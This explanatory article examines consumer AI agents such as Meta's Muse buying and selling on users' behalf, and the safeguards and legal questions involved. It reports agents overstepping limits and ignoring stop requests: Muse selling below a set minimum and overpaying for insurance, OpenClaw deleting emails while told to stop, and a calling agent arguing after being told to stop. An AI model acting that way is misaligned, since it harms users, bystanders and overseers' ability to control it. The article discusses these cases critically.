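SiliconANGLE reports that Muse pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that issues a new card number for each purchase. This keeps the user's real card details from the agent and the shop, but doesn't by itself stop the agent from buying the wrong thing.

A spending cap would stop some of that. One Meta employee said Muse had signed him up for dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, and a monthly cap of $300 would have blocked it. A cap also helps with approval fatigue, because the user can ignore it until the agent reaches it. But it has to count store credit and possible no-show fees as well as card payments, and it doesn't protect a seller whose agent accepts too low a price, because the agent hasn't spent anything.

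An agent has less need to ask first if an action is easy to reverse. Link guarantees returns without a fee, and Benning's agent got her out of the dinner booking. In Horvitz's framework, the ability to undo an unwanted action makes it less harmful, which lowers the confidence an agent needs before it acts. Undo doesn't help with a disclosed address or a non-refundable booking, and deleted files can be restored only if someone made a backup.

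An agent also has to stop when told to. Gizmodo reports that OpenClaw deleted the emails of Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, while she pleaded with it to stop. A stop button in the harness can end the run without relying on the model to interpret a message like hers.

Meta says Muse shows users a complete record of what it has done and what it plans to do. Robb found out about "allow always" through records, which are better evidence than an agent's account of itself, but they came too late to help with the sale. A list of planned actions could have helped if Robb had been reading it that evening, but people probably hand jobs to agents so that they don't have to watch.

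### People who never agreed

All of these limits protect the user. The buyer outside Robb's building had not chosen to deal with Muse, and he had no reliable way to tell which messages came from a person. Robb suggested labelling Muse's messages "Sent By Muse". This would take very little effort, and it might have led the buyer to question the message "Yep I'm here!"

Restaurants have had to deal with many AI agents. Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026) reports that the booking service Resy banned them because an agent can refresh a page thousands of times and book every table. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, took a call from a voice that sounded human but slightly off. When he asked, it said it was an AI. He told it never to call the restaurant again, and it argued with him.

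Undoing an agent's mistake can also shift the loss to someone else. When an agent cancels a table it should not have booked, its user gets the money back, but the restaurant may be left with an empty table. If thousands of agents book tentatively because their users can cancel for free, restaurants will probably charge larger deposits or go back to taking bookings by phone, as some London owners say they would like to do.

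Privacy is even harder to protect, because an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads what friends and relatives wrote. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press that these people may never have explicitly agreed to this. Asking every correspondent for permission would cause approval fatigue on a much larger scale, so the protection has to come from somewhere else. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants a standard way for developers to mark their apps off limits to agents, enforced by operating systems. Regulators can also restrict what companies do with the data afterwards. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*, Ireland's data protection authority got X to stop training AI on information about third parties that Grok Bot had collected, such as holiday photos sent to a friend who used the agent, though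 the agent can still read those photos.

### Who is bound by the deal?

Robb's buyer could reasonably have believed that he had bought a keyboard. In common-law countries and most of Canada, whether two people have a contract generally depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from their words and conduct. A seller's expectation that he would approve each offer matters little if the buyer could not know about it.

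Using software changes this less than one might expect. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, passed in 2000, allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a person. Under the American E-SIGN Act of the same year, a contract is not invalid just because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Legislators wrote both laws with much simpler programs in mind. Attribution is the difficult part when an agent does something its user did not foresee. Robb's choice of "Allow always" would probably count against him, because it gave Muse standing permission to write to buyers in his name.

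The case of the item offered at $100 below the seller's minimum is harder to decide. Muse broke a clear instruction, but a buyer could not have known that, so a court might well hold the seller to the price. That would be less likely if the price were so low that any buyer would suspect a mistake.

Companies have had little success in blaming their own software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong advice its chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That chatbot was on the airline's own website, whereas Muse is run by Meta and directed by an individual, so either could be held responsible. Meta's terms of service hold the user responsible for what the agent does. Those terms don't bind the buyer, and consumer law may limit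 how far Meta can rely on them, but they could leave a user with no claim against Meta if he has to honour a sale he never wanted the agent to make.
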